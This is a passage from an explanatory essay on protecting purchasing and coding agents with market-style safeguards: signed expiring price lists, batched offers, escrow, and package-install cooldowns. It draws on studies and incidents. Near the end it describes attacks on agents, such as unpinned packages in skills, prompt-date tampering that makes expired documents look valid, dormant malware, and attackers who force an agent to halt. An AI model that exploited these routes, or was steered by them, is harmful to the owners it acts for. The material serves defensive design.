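The publisher uses different keys to sign the timestamp file and the software. Someone who breaks into the server and steals the timestamp key can make an old list look current, but can't sign malicious software.

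A supplier could publish prices for purchasing agents in the same way. If the price list expired after one day, an attacker who intercepted it could keep an agent on old prices for at most a day, however rarely the supplier changed them. The supplier would have to re-sign the list every day, even when no price had changed. If its signing service failed, honest purchases would stop too, and that risk would tempt the supplier to choose a longer expiry.

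A signature doesn't make the content correct. A signed version of Aave's misdated exchange rate would have passed every check.

An expiry date differs from a statement of when a fact stops being true. A shop that has announced a price rise for 1 March can say that its current prices apply until 28 February, but a shop with no planned rise can only set an expiry date, by which it promises to confirm its prices again. In tests by Ahmed and colleagues, large models handled statements like the first shop's almost perfectly, although a document's date alone had barely helped.

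Further experiments suggest that the models were comparing dates. The researchers recorded the internal state a model formed when reading the current date in a prompt where the old evidence was still valid. They then copied that state into a prompt where the evidence had expired, which moved the model's preference strongly back towards the old answer. Copying the state formed at the document's own date had almost no effect. The tests covered two models, with at most 20 cases each.

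Ordinary software compares dates more reliably than a model does, so it makes sense to have software remove expired documents before the model reads them. Outdated facts are harder to remove from an agent's memory when the statements that replace them use short names. In Murshed's tests with such names, one method returned the current version of a fact first in 71% of cases when it matched names while saving facts. Matching the names in the question instead raised this to 83%, but left the old versions in memory.

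### Agents that take the first offer

A batch auction removes the reward for being slightly faster. Agents that shop on people's behalf may need a similar defence, because they tend to accept whichever offer arrives first.

Bansal and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents acted for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent could search for restaurants or building contractors, message them, receive priced proposals and pay. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented. A purchase counted as a success only if it included everything the customer had asked for.

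Agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. In the case with the weakest bias, GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first under some conditions. If real agents behaved this way, a business would gain more from replying quickly than from offering a better price, much as trading firms gain from faster equipment.

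The experiment measured which proposal won, but it includes no figure for how much customers lost by ignoring later ones. When several offers are equally good, a customer who takes the first loses nothing and saves time. All of these models are at least a year old.

The obvious remedy is to wait a fixed time and then show the model all the offers together. Bansal and colleagues didn't test this, but another of their results suggests it could work. When three identical businesses appeared together in a list of search results, the stronger models chose each about equally often, so their bias seems to come mainly from seeing offers one at a time.

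Collecting as many offers as possible would probably be a mistake. When the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers did worse with every model shown. Their total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. The researchers suspect that a longer list leads agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose proposals then arrive early and are accepted. Batching would address early acceptance but not the agents' difficulty with long lists.

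In a sensible version, the agent might ask five sellers for offers, wait 60 seconds, and let ordinary software discard the unsuitable offers and sort the rest by total price. Sellers would have to keep their offers open for a little longer than 60 seconds. Otherwise the first offer could be out of date by the time the agent chose it, and a seller could watch the market before deciding whether to honour its price. An exchange can make orders binding during an auction, but a restaurant that sends an agent a message may not consider it binding.

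### Refunds and escrow

Exchanges sometimes cancel trades made at absurd prices. An agent can get similar protection from refundable purchases or from escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer confirms that the purchase is as expected.

Suppose an agent books hotel stays at $500 each, and 3% of its bookings turn out worthless because it relied on old information. The expected loss is $15 per booking. If a refundable rate costs $10 more per booking, it recovers that cost only if someone catches at least two-thirds of the mistakes before the cancellation deadline.

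Jiang and colleagues suggest that after each action, a model could compare the result with what the user wanted and start again if the two don't match. They point out that this needs an extra observation and model call for every action, and that the model's answer may vary between runs. They haven't tested the method.

Free cancellation also lets customers delay their choice at the seller's expense. An agent could reserve five hotels, watch prices for a week and keep the cheapest. If many agents did this, hotels would charge more for refundable rooms or stop offering them to agents. Refunds also don't help when an agent has sent medical records to the wrong address, so the owner has to rely on a check before actions like that.

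### Keeping software out of date on purpose

Coding agents can be safer if they wait a few days before installing new releases of software packages. In September 2025 an attacker stole one maintainer's login and published malicious versions of about a dozen JavaScript packages, including chalk and debug. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, these packages have more than two billion combined weekly downloads, and the malicious versions were available for about two hours. An agent that always installs the newest release could easily have installed a malicious one.

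With a waiting period, or "cooldown", the installer ignores releases younger than a set age. This gives the package registry time to withdraw a bad release, much as Kraken's speed bump gives the other side of a trade time to withdraw a bad offer. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing software updates, now waits three days by default. Updates that fix a known security flaw still go out immediately, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026).

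A short wait before installing new package releases would probably have helped in many of the best-known attacks. *Minimum Release Age is an Underrated Supply Chain Defense*, by the blogger daniakash, surveys 21 incidents and finds that a seven-day wait would probably have blocked 11, shortened the exposure in 2 and had no effect on 8. Five of the 21 didn't involve a malicious package release, so the wait would probably have blocked 11 of the 16 that did. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, cites an earlier review by William Woodruff in which eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week.

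The cost of waiting is that urgent fixes may arrive late. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) measured how long projects in the Java ecosystem took to respond after the public disclosure of a flaw in a library they used. In the largest group of 445 cases, the median was 105 days. The table compares that delay with the survey's figures on how long each attack lasted:

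| Waiting period | Incidents avoided, out of 21 | Increase in a 105-day delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 6 | 1% |
| 3 days | 8 | 3% |
| 7 days | 11 | 7% |

The counts for one and three days leave out attacks whose length was too close to the limit or too vague to classify. Based on these figures, the wait seems to add relatively little delay for a typical project. It would affect a careful project more, because about a fifth of the 445 cases got a response within a week, and a seven-day wait could have at least doubled the delay in those cases.

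Long delays in updating software are dangerous. In *Software Updates Strategies*, Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci (2022) studied 350 campaigns by skilled hacking groups between 2008 and 2020. Compared with companies that updated immediately, those that waited a month would have faced 4.9 times the odds of a break-in, and those that waited three months would have faced 9.1 times the odds. But a company that installed only the updates that fixed published flaws would have needed just 12% of all updates, and its odds would not have differed significantly from those of a company that installed every update. The study covered five desktop programs, including Office and Flash, so the numbers may not apply to software libraries. It still supports the policy of installing fixes for published flaws at once and delaying all other updates.

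This exemption doesn't cover urgent fixes that maintainers sometimes release before anyone publishes a warning. An update tool will treat such a fix as an ordinary new version and hold it back, while an attacker can compare the two versions to work out what the flaw was. A commenter in the forum thread *We should all be using dependency cooldowns* also worries that attackers could exploit the exemption by labelling malware as a security fix. Another reply says that a maintainer or someone similar first has to approve an official security advisory, so a label in the release notes wouldn't be enough.

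Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, objects that people who wait to install a new release depend on others installing it first and getting hacked. This is less true when automated scanners find the problem, because they can do so even if everyone waits. Heffner, in *patch fast let it bake*, notes that the security company Socket flagged a malicious release of the popular package axios within about six minutes in March 2026.

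However, Datadog's *dependency cooldowns* warns that attackers may adapt by writing malware that stays inactive until the waiting period is over. The survey can't show how common this already is, because it includes only discovered attacks.

For the wait to work, a withdrawn package must also disappear everywhere. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found more than 4,500 malicious packages on major mirrors of PyPI, the main Python registry. People had downloaded them over 200,000 times. An agent that installs from an outdated mirror could wait a week and still get a package that PyPI had removed on the first day.

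Agents have an additional weakness when they use "skills", bundles of instructions and code for particular tasks. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration in which a skill contained a harmless script that installed a package without specifying a version. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong, but the attacker could publish a malicious version later, and the agent would install it the next time it ran the script. Specifying the version number in advance prevents this, but keeps the agent on that version until someone changes it.

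A waiting period is also easy to misconfigure. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted one before the three-day default existed, most commonly choosing seven days. Another project had misspelled the setting and so had no delay. The study didn't measure how many attacks the adopters avoided, and nobody seems to have measured this for coding agents either.

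### Where the comparison with markets breaks down

Kraken can make a held order binding because it controls the only route into its order book. When an agent collects quotes from three websites, no single operator controls all three. The agent can't stop a seller from withdrawing an offer, and one seller can't see what the agent has agreed with another. Large shopping platforms or payment companies could act as the operator, but they would then decide whose orders to delay, and some also sell goods themselves.

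An exchange also runs on one clock, while an agent and a publisher may use different ones. Expiry dates work only if those clocks roughly agree, and Nesbitt notes that a few hours' difference can decide whether a package passes a seven-day wait. The results of Ahmed and colleagues point to a more serious problem. If a model decides whether a document applies by comparing the document's dates with the current date, someone who can change the date in the model's prompt can make an expired document look valid again.

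The date on the information may also be misleading. For one type of package, Dependabot measures age from when the author saved the code instead of when they released it. Nesbitt points out that code saved 100 days ago and released yesterday would pass a seven-day check. An attacker could save a malicious version, wait a week, and then release it to users who think they are protected.

Price bands and safety margins also need a price, and many of an agent's beliefs aren't about prices. For example, the owner can't set a margin that would cover the loss if a supplier's safety licence had lapsed, but can require a fresh check of the licence before every order.

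Halts also create a risk for agents, because an attacker may want the agent to stop. A rival seller could keep changing harmless details on a shared page until the agent gave up, or report a competitor's product as dangerous. GitHub planned for false reports when it began importing malware warnings from outside sources. *How we took malware advisories beyond npm* describes the risk that a false report could label a widely used package as malware, or that someone could take over a source and publish a batch of such reports. As one safeguard, GitHub limits the number of warnings in each import.

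An agent's owner can likewise limit what a halt affects. The halt could block new purchases but still let the agent cancel orders and install security fixes, so an attacker who triggered it would gain less.
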